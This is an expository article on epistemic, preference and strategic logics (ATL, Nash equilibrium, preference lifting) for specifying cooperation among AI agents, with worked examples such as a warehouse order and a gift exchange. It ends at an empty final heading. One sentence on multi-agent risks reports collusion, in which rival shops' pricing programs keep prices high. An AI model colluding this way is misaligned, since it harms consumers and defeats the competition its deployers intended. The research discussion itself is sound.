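# Logics of knowledge, preference and strategy for specifying cooperation between AI agents

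## The basic tools: knowledge, preference, ability and equilibrium

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, robots or people acting in a shared environment, where what each gets depends partly on what the others do. Designers of such a system usually want the agents to achieve something together, such as finding a meeting time that everyone can make, or making sure that two programs never overwrite a database at once. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must, can or will do, written so that someone can check whether it is true in a model of the system. Logicians have built formal languages for the ingredients of such statements: what agents know, what they prefer, what they can bring about alone or together, and what they will do if they pursue their own goals.

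Specifying cooperation is easiest when one company builds every agent, because the company can give them all the same goal. It is harder when the agents come from different parties. If a buyer's purchasing agent meets a seller's sales agent in a marketplace, the marketplace's designer cannot change either agent's goals and often cannot inspect how the agents work. The designer still has to state what the two should achieve together, without assuming that they share a goal.

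Much of the AI research on this problem is called "cooperative AI". *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) defines it as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, "find ways to improve their joint welfare". Agents can do this without sharing goals, so the definition covers a deal between a buyer and a seller. The paper names four capabilities that cooperation draws on: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that hold, and building institutions such as norms or legal systems. It also warns that agents who are good at cooperating can use the skill to exclude others.

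Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list the ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as when the pricing programs of rival shops keep prices high. In a small experiment on miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull over to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull over to the left). The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 without this training. GPT-3.5 was an old model even then and the failure rates are no guide to current systems, but agents built on any model can block the road if some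 pull over to the right and others to the left, even though either convention works when all of them follow it.

### Knowledge

Suppose a warehouse runs a stock-keeping program, agent a, and a customer's purchasing program, agent b, is about to place an order. The only fact that matters, p, is that the part is in stock. A possible world is one complete way things might be, as the model represents them, and the modeller decides how much detail counts as complete. In world w1 p is true, and in world w2 it is false. Agent a can tell w1 from w2 because it reads the shelf sensors, but agent b cannot because it has no such data.

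The formula K_a φ, read "agent a knows φ", is true at a world when φ holds in every world that a cannot tell apart from it. Logicians define many other operators in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) gives the general clause, in which the operator applied to φ is true at w if φ is true at every world that a given relation links to w. The operator expresses knowledge when the relation is "a cannot tell these worlds apart".

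Let w1 be the actual world. Agent a can tell w1 apart from every other world, and p is true at w1, so K_a p is true. Agent b considers both w1 and w2 possible. Since p is true at w1 and false at w2, K_b p and K_b not-p are both false. The nested formula K_b (K_a p or K_a not-p) means that b knows that a knows whether the part is in stock. It is true because K_a p holds at w1 and K_a not-p holds at w2, which makes the formula inside the brackets true at both worlds that b considers possible. Agent b therefore has a good reason to ask a.

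Saying that an agent "knows" φ means only that its information rules out every world in which φ is false. This definition is a strong idealisation. Whatever follows from φ also holds in every world the agent considers possible, so the agent "knows" every logical consequence of what it knows, including theorems that no real program could derive in time.

Common knowledge is a stronger condition, which requires that everyone in the group knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This can be established without checking infinitely many formulas. A fact is common knowledge if it holds at every world that can be reached from the actual world by following links between worlds that some agent cannot tell apart, where each step may use a different agent's link. In the warehouse model, p is not common knowledge, because b's link leads from w1 to w2, where p is false,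 but "a knows whether p" is common knowledge, because it holds at both worlds.

The endless nesting matters whenever each agent will act only if it is certain that the other will act too. Suppose a sends b a note whenever the part is in stock, over a line that sometimes loses notes. There are three possible worlds: the part is in stock and the note arrived, the part is in stock and the note got lost, and the part is out of stock and a sent nothing. Agent a cannot tell whether its note arrived, and b, when it hears nothing, cannot tell whether a note got lost or the part is out of stock. If the note did arrive, both agents know p. But a considers it possible that the note got lost, and in that world b does not know p, so K_a K_b p is false. If b sends an acknowledgement and it arrives, K_a K_b p becomes true, but b cannot tell whether it arrived, so K_b K_a K_b p is false. No finite number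 of acknowledgements establishes every level. A notice that both agents read in each other's presence does, because it rules out the out-of-stock world for both of them at once.

### Preference

A model of knowledge doesn't describe what the agents want, so a modeller adds a preference order, which is an agent's ranking of worlds, outcomes or whole courses of events. The notation w ≥_a w′ means that agent a considers w at least as good as w′. The usual assumptions are that every world is at least as good as itself, that the ranking is transitive (if w is at least as good as v, and v as u, then w is at least as good as u), and that the agent can compare any two worlds. If these hold and there are finitely many outcomes, the modeller can replace the ranking with numbers, called utilities, where a higher number marks a better outcome. The numbers record only the order, so the fact that 4 is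 twice 2 has no meaning unless the modeller adds assumptions that give it one, for instance to evaluate gambles.

Choosing the preference order is harder than writing it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the six founding members of the European Economic Community vote on how many millions to spend on a border-protection scheme. Italy thinks the right sum is between 5 and 10 million. This could mean that it ranks every sum in that range above every sum outside it and is otherwise indifferent, or that it also prefers more to less within the range. Both orders satisfy all the assumptions, so the modeller needs facts about Italy to choose between them.

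Preference logic began by ranking sentences and only later turned to ranking possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces it to the philosopher Sören Halldén, who in 1957 added the connectives "better than" and "equally as good as" to propositional logic and gave laws for them: if p is better than q, then q is not better than p, and if p is better than q and q is better than r, then p is better than r. Georg Henrik von Wright adopted these laws in *The Logic of Preference* (1963) and interpreted preferring p to q as preferring p without q to q without p. He also required the preference to hold both when any unrelated fact r is true and when it is false. This requirement fails if r can be replaced by any sentence, because replacing it with p makes half of the requirement rank the contradiction "p and not p" above something else. Many later systems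 omit this requirement but keep von Wright's other principles, and the status of many proposed laws is still unsettled. The later approach ranks possible worlds and uses an explicit rule to derive preferences between sentences, called lifted preferences, so which laws hold depends on the rule chosen.

### A small game

When several agents with preferences act at the same time, the model is a game, which consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, the outcome of every combination of actions, and each agent's preferences over the outcomes. The payoffs below are for the Prisoner's Dilemma and come from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023). The first number in each cell is agent 1's utility, and the second is agent 2's.

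| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's action after every possible history. Here each agent moves once and there is no history, so a strategy is a choice between cooperating and defecting. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so cooperating is a dominated strategy, meaning that the agent has another strategy that does better whatever the others do. The table is symmetric, so the same is true for agent 2.

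A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this table. From 3, 3 either agent gains by switching to defection, from 0, 4 agent 1 gains by switching, and from 4, 0 agent 2 does. From 1, 1 an agent that switches alone loses a point. Yet both agents would rather be at 3, 3. A Pareto improvement is a move from one outcome to another that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off, and outcomes that admit no such improvement lie on the Pareto frontier. Every outcome in this table except the equilibrium lies on the frontier.

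Hammond and colleagues build their definition of conflict on this idea. When agents' interests partly agree and partly clash, they count any outcome off the Pareto frontier as conflict, even if nothing resembling a fight takes place. Mutual defection therefore counts as conflict, but the outcome in which one agent gets 4 and the other 0 does not, because the second agent can gain only if the first loses. This is a limit of the Pareto standard, which identifies waste but doesn't assess fairness.

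Equilibrium also has limits as a way to predict behaviour. Some games have several equilibria. If everyone drives on the left, nobody gains by switching alone, and the same is true if everyone drives on the right, so equilibrium alone does not determine which side a newcomer should choose. In other games, some agent would gain by switching from any combination of definite actions. An equilibrium also predicts behaviour only if the agents pursue the preferences that the modeller wrote into the table.

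### Ability over time

The payoff table covers a single simultaneous move, but most systems that engineers care about continue over many moves, and engineers often want to know which agents, acting together, can guarantee a given outcome. The European Economic Community's voting rules give a simple example of this kind of power. An act that the Commission had proposed needed 12 votes in the Council. France, Germany and Italy had 4 each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. France, Germany and Italy together could thus ensure adoption however the others voted, and no country could do so alone. Luxembourg added nothing to any coalition, because the other countries all had even numbers of votes and so could never have a total of exactly 11, the only total that Luxembourg's vote would raise to the threshold. If the Commission had not proposed the act, the rules also required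 at least four states in favour, and then Luxembourg could matter as the fourth. All of this follows from the voting rules, regardless of what the six countries wanted.

Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, extends this kind of reasoning to systems that change over time. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, designed it for open systems, whose behaviour depends partly on an environment the designer does not control. Their models, called concurrent game structures, have a set of agents and a finite set of states, each labelled with the basic facts true there. At every state, each agent has at least one available move. All agents move at once, and a transition function maps the current state and their moves to exactly one next state.

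Their first example has two processes, a and b, and two variables, x and y, which can each be true or false. Process a controls x. While x is false, a may leave it or set it to true, and once x is true it stays true. Process b controls y in the same way. There are four states, which one can call "neither", "x only", "y only" and "both". From "neither" the next state depends on the two moves like this:

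| | b leaves y | b sets y |
|---|---|---|
| a leaves x | neither | y only |
| a sets x | x only | both |

At "x only", process a has a single move, which changes nothing, and b can still choose. At "y only", the roles are reversed. At "both", the state no longer changes.

ATL places the ability operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ before a statement about the future, where C is a coalition, meaning any set of agents considered as acting together. The operator means that C has a joint strategy that ensures the statement is true, whatever the agents outside C do. The truth clauses below follow *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, 2006), which states them for a close relative of concurrent game structures.

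- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ next φ is true at a state if C has a joint strategy such that, in every course of events compatible with it, φ holds at the next state.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ always φ is true if C has a joint strategy under which φ holds now and at every later state.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ (φ until ψ) is true if C has a joint strategy under which ψ holds at some point, now or later, and φ holds at every state before that point.

"Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ". The operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ reduces to older notions in two cases. If C contains every agent, it means that some course of events has the property, and if C is empty, it means that every course of events does.

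At the state "neither", ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ next x is true, since a can set x and x is then true in both possible next states. ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ next y is false, because a has no control over y. ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ always not-x is true, because a can leave x alone forever. ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ (not-x until y) is false, even though a controls x, because "until" requires y to become true at some point and b may never set it. But b can guarantee this goal alone by setting y on its first move, since x is false at the only earlier state, whatever a does.

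The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ eventually (x and y) takes longer to evaluate. It means that a alone can ensure that x and y are eventually both true. We evaluate it by working backwards from the goal.

1. Collect the states where "x and y" already holds. There is one, "both".
2. Add every state from which a has a move that leads into the collection whatever b does. From "y only", a sets x, b can change nothing, and the next state is "both", so "y only" joins. From "x only" the outcome depends on b, who may leave y false, so it stays out. From "neither", if a sets x the next state is "x only" or "both", and if a leaves x it is "neither" or "y only". Neither move is safe, so "neither" stays out as well.
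3. Repeat with the larger collection, "both" and "y only". From "neither", each of a's moves can still lead outside it. From "x only" b can still refuse. Nothing new joins, and the computation stops.

The formula is true at "both" and "y only" and false at the other two states, so process a can finish the job alone, but only after b has done its part. For the coalition of a and b, the same procedure adds all the remaining states in one round, so ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩ eventually (x and y) is true everywhere.

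These clauses let a strategy depend on the system's entire history so far. Real agents see only part of that history, so an agent's strategy must be uniform, meaning that it prescribes the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart.

### Checking a model, and asking whether any model exists

The backward computation is an example of model checking, which means computing whether a formula is true in a given model. Alur and colleagues show that the time model checking takes for ATL grows only in proportion to the size of the structure and the length of the formula, which makes it sound very fast.

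The bound assumes that the input lists every state, a limitation that van der Hoek and colleagues examine in their paper. A system with n yes-or-no variables can have 2ⁿ states, so thirty variables can give more than a billion. Engineers instead write a short program in a modelling language, and the checker generates the states from it. ATL model checking is EXPTIME-complete in the length of that program, which means that in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with that length. The low running time also depends on the number of agents being fixed. If agents see only part of the state, Alur and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

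Before there is a model to check, a designer can ask whether a formula could be true in any model at all, which logicians call satisfiability. Schewe's *ATL\* Satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete* explains that model checking comes after someone has implemented a system, while a satisfiability check determines whether a system that meets the specification exists. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ next y is false at "neither" in the two-process example, but it is satisfiable, since one could build a different system in which a controls y. A requirement that gives two users full control of the same door, so that a can ensure that it is open at the next moment and b can ensure that it is closed, is unsatisfiable, because if both used their strategies at once, the door would have to be both open and closed. A designer who finds this out early can avoid trying to build a system that cannot exist.

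Satisfiability is usually harder than model checking. For ATL it is EXPTIME-complete, and Walther, Lutz and colleagues extended this result, in *ATL Satisfiability is Indeed ExpTime-Complete*, to the case where the set of agents is not fixed in advance. But van der Hoek and colleagues found that model checking is also EXPTIME-complete when the model is given as a short program. The common advice that model checking is easier therefore holds for models small enough to write out in full, but is not guaranteed to hold for the models that people use in practice.

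### What ATL leaves out

ATL can express what agents are able to do, but not what they want. For example, one can model the Prisoner's Dilemma as a concurrent game structure with a starting state and one further state for each of the four outcomes. The formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ next "both cooperated" is true at the start, since the two agents together can choose to cooperate. If the payoffs change so that cooperating is better for each agent whatever the other does, the states, moves and transitions stay the same, and so does the truth of every ATL formula about who did what. ATL therefore cannot distinguish a game in which self-interested agents will harm each other by defecting from one in which they will cooperate unprompted.

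We can represent some of the payoffs by adding basic facts such as "agent 1 gets at least 3", but this is of limited help. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ next "agent 1 gets at least 3" is false with the original payoffs because agent 2 might defect. It stays false for the same reason even if we raise both of agent 2's payoffs for cooperating to 5, which would make defecting foolish. An ATL formula can therefore be true of a coalition whose members have every reason to sabotage the result, or false of a single agent who could safely count on it.

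*Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* (2023), a survey, makes the same criticism in general terms. Standard ATL treats the members of a coalition as complete allies and everyone else as complete adversaries or a random environment, but most real agents are none of these. The logics that the survey covers cannot express "agent a has the goal G". They can only express that a has a strategy that guarantees G, and the reader has to interpret G as a's goal. The newer ones let the other agents pursue their own goals, but they need more complicated operators to do so.

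### The case for formal specification

One reason to write requirements as formulas is that plain language can hide ambiguities that a formula exposes. Alur and colleagues give an example from hardware. Engineers checking how the processors of a machine called Gigamax share memory wanted to be sure that no processor could be permanently blocked from a memory cell. In an older logic, they wrote that it is always possible for processor a eventually to read and to write. That formula is true even if a gets access only when all the other processors cooperate. The ATL version, with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ in front of "eventually", is true only if a can secure access no matter what the others do. "Never permanently blocked" could mean either, but only the ATL version rules out one hostile or faulty component shutting a out.

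Another answer comes from rational verification, which checks whether a property holds in some or all equilibria of a system rather than in all its possible runs. Researchers in this field argue that a system could do many things that self-interested agents would never choose to do. A designer who looks only at what the system could do may guard against harmless possibilities and overlook the behaviour that the agents' incentives favour.

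Equilibrium analysis can reveal that a system will fail badly even when each of its parts looks fine. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the overall quality is the lower of the two choices. People care about overall quality, and the agents care almost entirely about it too. Each agent's utility is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 plus 4, which is 10. If both choose 6, each gets 8, and an agent that drops to 5 gets 9. An agent gains by dropping one level from any tie down to 1, and an agent above the other always gains by matching or undercutting it. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that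 typical learning algorithms, each improving only its own agent's utility, would also end up there. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the quality scale, so giving each agent almost perfect goals is not enough to prevent this outcome.

They argue for game theory without mentioning logical languages, but "the service is worthless in every equilibrium" is the kind of statement that a specification can express and a program can check. They also acknowledge that the standard theory does not fit AI agents very well. Suppose two programs can read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects otherwise, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, because a player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1. The payoffs are the same as in the table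 above, but the prediction reverses because the model now includes the programs' ability to read each other's code.

Given an accurate model of what the agents know, want and can do, designers can use formal specification to check a requirement before they deploy the system. They can find where the requirement is ambiguous, whether agents who are able to meet it will also be willing to, and whether some equilibrium defeats its purpose. How useful this is depends on whether people can build such models for the AI agents they actually have, and whether those agents behave as the preferences in the model predict.

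## Two people choosing gifts: knowledge of another's preferences

In *If You're Happy, Then You Know It*, Azimipour and Naumov (2021) define what it means for an agent to be happy or sad about a fact, using only knowledge and a preference order. In their example, Sanaz may post a gift to Pavel. If it reaches him, he posts a thank-you note back, and either item can get lost on the way. The model of this story has four possible worlds.

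| World | What happened | Sanaz cannot tell it from | Pavel cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | Sanaz sent nothing | – | v |
| v | The gift got lost | u | t |
| u | The gift arrived, the note got lost | v | w |
| w | Both arrived | – | u |

Sanaz and Pavel have the same preferences. They rank the worlds in which the gift arrives, u and w, above those in which it doesn't, t and v. They also rank t, in which Sanaz sends nothing, above v, in which the gift gets lost.

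The formula H_a φ means "agent a is happy about φ". It is true at a world x when three conditions hold:

1. φ is true in every world that a cannot tell apart from x, so a knows φ.
2. Agent a ranks every world where φ is true above every world where φ is false.
3. φ is false in at least one world of the model.

The formula S_a φ, "agent a is sad about φ", has the same conditions except that the ranking in condition 2 is reversed. Condition 3 excludes statements that cannot be false, such as 2 + 2 = 4, because nobody is happy about them. Happiness in this sense is closer to knowing that something welcome is true than to a feeling, but the definition makes claims about another person's state of mind computable.

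Let g stand for "Pavel received the gift".

| Formula | t | v | u | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H_p g (Pavel is happy about the gift) | false | false | true | true |
| H_s g (Sanaz is happy that he got it) | false | false | false | true |
| H_s H_p g (Sanaz is happy that he is happy) | false | false | false | true |
| H_p H_s g (Pavel is happy that she is happy) | false | false | false | false |
| S_p not-g (Pavel is sad that he got no gift) | true | true | false | false |
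| S_s not-g (Sanaz is sad that he got no gift) | true | false | false | false |

At u, Pavel has the gift and is happy about it. Sanaz has no note from him, so she considers v possible, where the gift got lost, and she fails condition 1. She is happy that he has the gift only at w, where she has his note. There she is also happy that he is happy, because H_p g is true in exactly the same worlds as g. Pavel can never be happy that she is happy. Sanaz doesn't acknowledge his note, so even at w he considers u possible, where she doesn't know that the gift arrived.

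If the gift gets lost, Pavel is sad that he got no gift, but Sanaz is not, because she still thinks it may have arrived. She is sad that he got no gift only in the world where she never sent it.

### From ranking worlds to ranking statements

Condition 2 is one of many possible rules for turning a ranking of worlds into a preference between two statements, g and not-g, and it is a demanding one. Suppose Pavel likes both gifts and sunny days, and the model contains a rainy world with a gift and a sunny world without one. He can be happy about the gift only if he ranks the rainy world higher, and about the sun only if he ranks the sunny world higher, so he can't be happy about both, even in different worlds. Azimipour and Naumov include this restriction as an axiom: if an agent is happy about φ in some world and about ψ in some world, then one of the two statements implies the other throughout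 the model. The gift story avoids this conflict only because it contains so few facts.

They compare their definition with an approach by Emiliano Lorini and François Schwarzentruber, in which the modeller marks some worlds as good for an agent and condition 2 requires only that φ be true in all of them. Pavel can then be happy about both the gift and the sun. If w is the only good world, every result in the table above stays the same. But the modeller has to decide which worlds count as good, and a ranking often doesn't settle this. For example, if two friends want to eat together but prefer different restaurants, the ranking may not determine whether a shared meal at the other's favourite is a good world or only a tolerable one.

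The general difficulty is that most statements are true in several worlds, some of which the agent likes better than others. A ranking of worlds therefore doesn't settle which of two statements the agent prefers. Suppose Pavel is about to leave on a trip. He will get a novel, a scarf or a travel guide, and it will arrive on time or late. A late guide is useless to him. From best to worst, he ranks the six worlds like this: guide on time, novel on time, scarf on time, novel late, scarf late, guide late. Three common rules for deciding whether he prefers φ to ψ give different answers:

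| Does Pavel prefer … | Every φ-world beats every ψ-world | All else equal | Some φ-world beats every ψ-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| on time to late? | yes | yes | yes |
| the novel to the scarf? | no | yes | yes |
| the guide to the scarf? | no | no | yes |

The "every" rule gives no preference for the novel because a late novel is worse than a scarf on time. The all-else-equal rule compares only worlds with the same arrival time, so it gives a preference for the novel, which is better than the scarf both on time and late. It gives no preference for the guide, because a late guide is worse than a late scarf. The "some" rule still gives a preference for the guide, because a guide on time is better than any other outcome.

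The appropriate rule depends on who controls the remaining facts. If Pavel can choose the delivery date, the "some" rule makes sense, since he will choose a date that makes the guide useful. If Sanaz relies on an unreliable post, a preference under the "some" rule is a poor reason to send the guide, because she may bring about the worst world. The "every" rule never carries this risk, but it often leaves the choice undecided.

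Comparing worlds with all else equal is a natural compromise, and it is the idea behind von Wright's requirement about unrelated facts, but it is hard to decide what counts as "else". *An epistemic logic of preferences* (Naumov and Ovchinnikova, 2023) gives an example in which Alex prefers buying a cantaloupe to buying apples, and the language also contains the statement "Alex's receipt shows a cantaloupe". Holding every other basic statement fixed then means comparing a world in which Alex buys a cantaloupe and pays for it with one in which he buys apples and tricks the till into charging him for a cantaloupe, which is not what anyone means by preferring cantaloupes. The opposite problem arises when the language has too few statements. If it had no way to express "on time", the rule would compare a late novel with a punctual scarf and become the same as the "every" rule.

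Johan van Benthem, Patrick Girard and Olivier Roy proposed in 2009 that the modeller list the statements to hold fixed. This works well for finite lists. Naumov and Ovchinnikova point out that an infinite list can contain the preference formula being evaluated, which makes the definition circular.

### When the rule itself changes

*Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (Chang, 2026) argues that agents themselves switch rules, rather than following one that the modeller fixes in advance. It illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other saves all 600 with probability one third and nobody with probability two thirds. People tend to choose the certain programme when the description is about how many survive, and the gamble when it is about how many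 die. On Chang's reading, everyone ranks the worlds the same way under both descriptions, with 600 survivors best, then 200, then none. The description changes the rule they apply. People compare the worst cases when they read about survival, which favours the certain programme, and the best cases when they read about death, which favours the gamble.

Logicians already know how to handle changes in the ranking of worlds, but Chang proves that such a switch cannot be described as one for any rule that matches the ranking whenever each of the two statements is true in only one world. Suppose an agent keeps the old rule and changes the ranking to imitate the new rule. The comparisons between single worlds must still come out as before, so the ranking cannot have changed, and the two rules must be the same. Chang's logic therefore evaluates each formula at a world together with a lifting rule,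 and it can express any rule definable in first-order logic from the ranking and the two sets of worlds.

The theorem is sound but doesn't show that people in the experiment switch rules. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reversal to differences in how people value gains and losses. Comparing best or worst cases also ignores the probabilities, which were part of the question. The more practical result for a modeller concerns which rules preserve the basic properties of a ranking. One weak rule says that φ is at least as good as ψ if some φ-world is at least as good as some ψ-world. In Pavel's ranking, "scarf late" is then at least as good as "guide", because it beats a late guide, and "guide" is at least as good as "novel on time", because a guide on time beats that. But "scarf late" is not at least as good as "novel on time". A lifted preference can therefore lack a basic property, here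 transitivity, even when the underlying ranking has it. Chang proves that no algorithm can decide, for every rule, whether the rule preserves such properties.

### Comparing only what the agent thinks possible

Naumov and Ovchinnikova keep the "every" rule but apply it only to worlds the agent hasn't ruled out. Their formula φ ▷_a ψ, read "agent a prefers φ to ψ", is true at a world w if, for any two worlds u and u′ that agent a cannot tell apart from w, agent a ranks u above u′ whenever φ is true at u and ψ is true at u′.

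The main example is Alex in a fruit shop. Each fruit is on sale or at its regular price, and his ranking, from best to worst, is cantaloupe on sale, apples on sale, bananas on sale, apples at the regular price, bananas at the regular price, cantaloupe at the regular price. With two possible prices for each of three fruits and three fruits he might buy, there are 24 worlds. At the door he can't rule out any of them, and he has no preference between any two fruits. Then he sees that cantaloupes are at the regular price. Buying a cantaloupe is now the worst option in every world he considers possible, so he prefers both apples and bananas to it. He has no preference between apples and bananas until he learns that apples are on sale. This leaves six worlds, which differ only in the price of bananas and in what he buys, and he now prefers apples because he ranks apples on sale above bananas at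 either price.

Several of the axioms show how this kind of preference behaves:

- **Introspection:** if a prefers φ to ψ, then a knows this.
- **Monotonicity:** if a knows that φ implies ψ, and prefers ψ to χ, then a prefers φ to χ. The same replacement works on the less preferred side.
- **Strictness:** if a prefers φ to ψ, then φ and ψ are not both true.
- **Disjunction:** if a prefers φ to χ and ψ to χ, then a prefers "φ or ψ" to χ.
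- **Transitivity:** if a prefers φ to ψ and ψ to χ, and ψ is true, then a prefers φ to χ.

Naumov and Ovchinnikova prove that their full list is sound and complete. Soundness means that every formula derivable from the axioms is true at every world of every model. Completeness means that every formula true at every world of every model is derivable from the axioms. So if a formula about knowledge and preference doesn't follow from the axioms, it is false in some model, and a designer who was relying on the formula can look for that model. Completeness guarantees that the axioms match the definition, but the definition may still not describe people's preferences accurately.

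The transitivity axiom needs the extra condition that ψ is true because of a weakness in the definition of preference. If a knows that ψ is false, there are no ψ-worlds to compare, so a prefers everything to ψ and also prefers ψ to everything. Without the condition, one could use such a ψ to prove that a prefers any statement to any other. Naumov and Ovchinnikova accept the consequences of the definition and call them adaptive preferences. Once Alex learns that he has not won gold, he prefers silver, which is reasonable enough. But once he learns that he has a terminal disease, he also "prefers" dying to staying alive, because he no longer considers it possible that he will live. Similarly, a specification that requires a buyer to prefer a deal to no deal would be vacuously true of a buyer who knows that there will be no deal. The remedy is to add that the agent considers both φ and ψ possible,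 which the language can express as "not K_a not-φ" and "not K_a not-ψ".

A second weakness appears in games. Naumov and Ovchinnikova state that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who doesn't know the other's move prefers defecting to cooperating. Under the operator, this would require the player to rank mutual defection above mutual cooperation, but both players rank them the other way round. The operator therefore misses this preference, even though the player would prefer defecting after learning the other's move, whichever it was. The all-else-equal rule captures the preference if it holds the other's move fixed, because cooperating is a dominated strategy.

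### Being unsure what someone else wants

In the gift story, Sanaz is often unsure whether Pavel is happy but never unsure whether he would like the gift, although most people worry about this when they buy one. The model cannot represent this uncertainty because condition 2 in the definition of happiness refers to the whole set of worlds and to Pavel's ranking, and neither depends on which world is actual.

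Suppose agent b has the same ranking of worlds in every world, and a rule lifts this ranking to a preference between propositions by comparing all the φ-worlds of the model with all the ψ-worlds. Under any such rule, whether b prefers φ to ψ depends only on b's ranking and the two sets of worlds. None of these varies from world to world, so "b prefers φ to ψ" is true either everywhere or nowhere. If it is true everywhere, it is true in every world that agent a considers possible, so a knows it. For the same reason, everyone knows that a knows it, and so on without end. A modeller who gives each agent one ranking and uses such a rule has therefore made all preferences common knowledge, perhaps without noticing. In a model of a marketplace, the seller's program would know the buyer's program's preferences before either had sent a message.

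One solution is to let b's preferences depend on what b knows, as Naumov and Ovchinnikova do. Suppose Sanaz has not yet decided whether to give Pavel a novel or a scarf. Pavel is either a keen reader or someone who feels the cold, and he knows which. There are four worlds, one for each combination of gift and taste, and Pavel has a single ranking that puts the two worlds in which the gift suits him above the two in which it doesn't. Let q stand for "Pavel prefers getting the novel to getting the scarf", in the sense of ▷_p. If he is a reader, he considers only the two reader worlds possible, and the one with the novel is better, so q is true. If he feels the cold, q is false. Sanaz can't tell his taste, so K_s q and K_s not-q are both false. But she knows that he knows whether q is true, so K_s (K_p q or K_p not-q) is true. If the rule compared all four worlds instead, q would require a novel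 for someone who feels the cold to be better than a scarf for a reader. It isn't, so Pavel would have no preference in any world, and Sanaz would know that.

Now suppose Pavel doesn't know whether his sister has told Sanaz about his taste. The gift doesn't affect whether q is true, so four situations cover every case.

| Situation | q | K_s q | K_p K_s q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, sister told Sanaz | true | true | false |
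| Reader, sister said nothing | true | false | false |
| Feels the cold, sister told Sanaz | false | false | false |
| Feels the cold, sister said nothing | false | false | false |

In the first situation, Sanaz knows that Pavel prefers the novel, but he doesn't know that she knows, because he considers the second situation possible. Sanaz also knows that he doesn't know this, so K_s not-K_p K_s q is true, and she can surprise him. Agents can also exploit such differences in knowledge, for example by voting insincerely once they know what the others want.

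The other solution is to attach a separate ranking to each world. In the reader worlds, Pavel's ranking puts every novel world above every scarf world, and in the others it does the reverse. Sanaz is then unsure of his preference because she doesn't know which ranking is his. The two methods give the same answers here, but they differ when an agent doesn't know its own taste. With separate rankings, the modeller can make two worlds with opposite rankings indistinguishable to Pavel, so that he has a preference without knowing what it is. The introspection axiom rules this out for ▷. If Pavel doesn't know his own taste, he has no preference between the gifts. Separate rankings seem better for describing someone who will discover on unwrapping the scarf that they had wanted it all along, and ▷ seems better for someone who hasn't made up their mind.

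### Preferring agents for what they prefer

People also choose partners, colleagues and suppliers partly by what those others value. Jiang and Naumov (2024), in *A logic of higher-order preferences*, study this by ranking agents instead of worlds. Their formulas are true or false of agents, like the phrase "is a philosopher", and each agent has its own ranking of all the agents. The formula L φ, "likes those who φ", is true of agent a when a ranks every agent who satisfies φ above every agent who doesn't. L φ is also a property of agents, so L can be applied to it again. For example, L L "is a philosopher" is true of anyone who likes those who like philosophers.

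Jiang and Naumov illustrate this with a remark attributed to Steve Jobs, in which A players hire other A players, B players hire C players, and C players hire D players. Suppose D players have no preferences. L "is a D player" is then true only of C players. B players rank every C player above everyone else, so L L "is a D player" is true of B players, meaning that they like those who like D players. B players therefore hire C players, who go on to hire D players, even though B players don't prefer D players to anyone.

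The same structure could describe an agent that prefers to trade with those who prefer honest partners. Jiang and Naumov give a sound and complete list of axioms for the logic, and an algorithm can decide which formulas are valid. But L uses the "every" rule, so it is rigid in the same way. By one axiom, if an agent likes those who φ and also likes those who ψ, then either everyone who φ also ψ or everyone who ψ also φ. An employer therefore can't like both honest candidates and skilled candidates if one candidate is honest but unskilled and another is skilled but dishonest. The language also has no knowledge operator. It can express that a buyer likes sellers who like honest partners, but not that the buyer knows which sellers these are, and the buyer can't use the preference to choose a seller without knowing that.

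### News, suggestions and commands

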